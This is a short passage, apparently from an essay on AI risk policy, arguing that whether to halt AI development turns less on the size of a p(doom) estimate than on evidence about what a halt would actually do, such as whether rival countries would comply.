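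If the threshold is 30%, her estimate doesn't justify stopping development. An advocate of stopping could lower the threshold by counting future generations in the damage, and if there are enough of them, the threshold falls almost to zero. The size of the risk then hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether stopping would reduce the risk at all. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would increase it, while supporters of a halt think it would give safety research time to catch up. Evidence about what a halt would do might settle that disagreement, but a better estimate of p(doom) would not. Useful evidence would include whether rival countries would keep to a halt and how much safety researchers could learn without more capable models to study.
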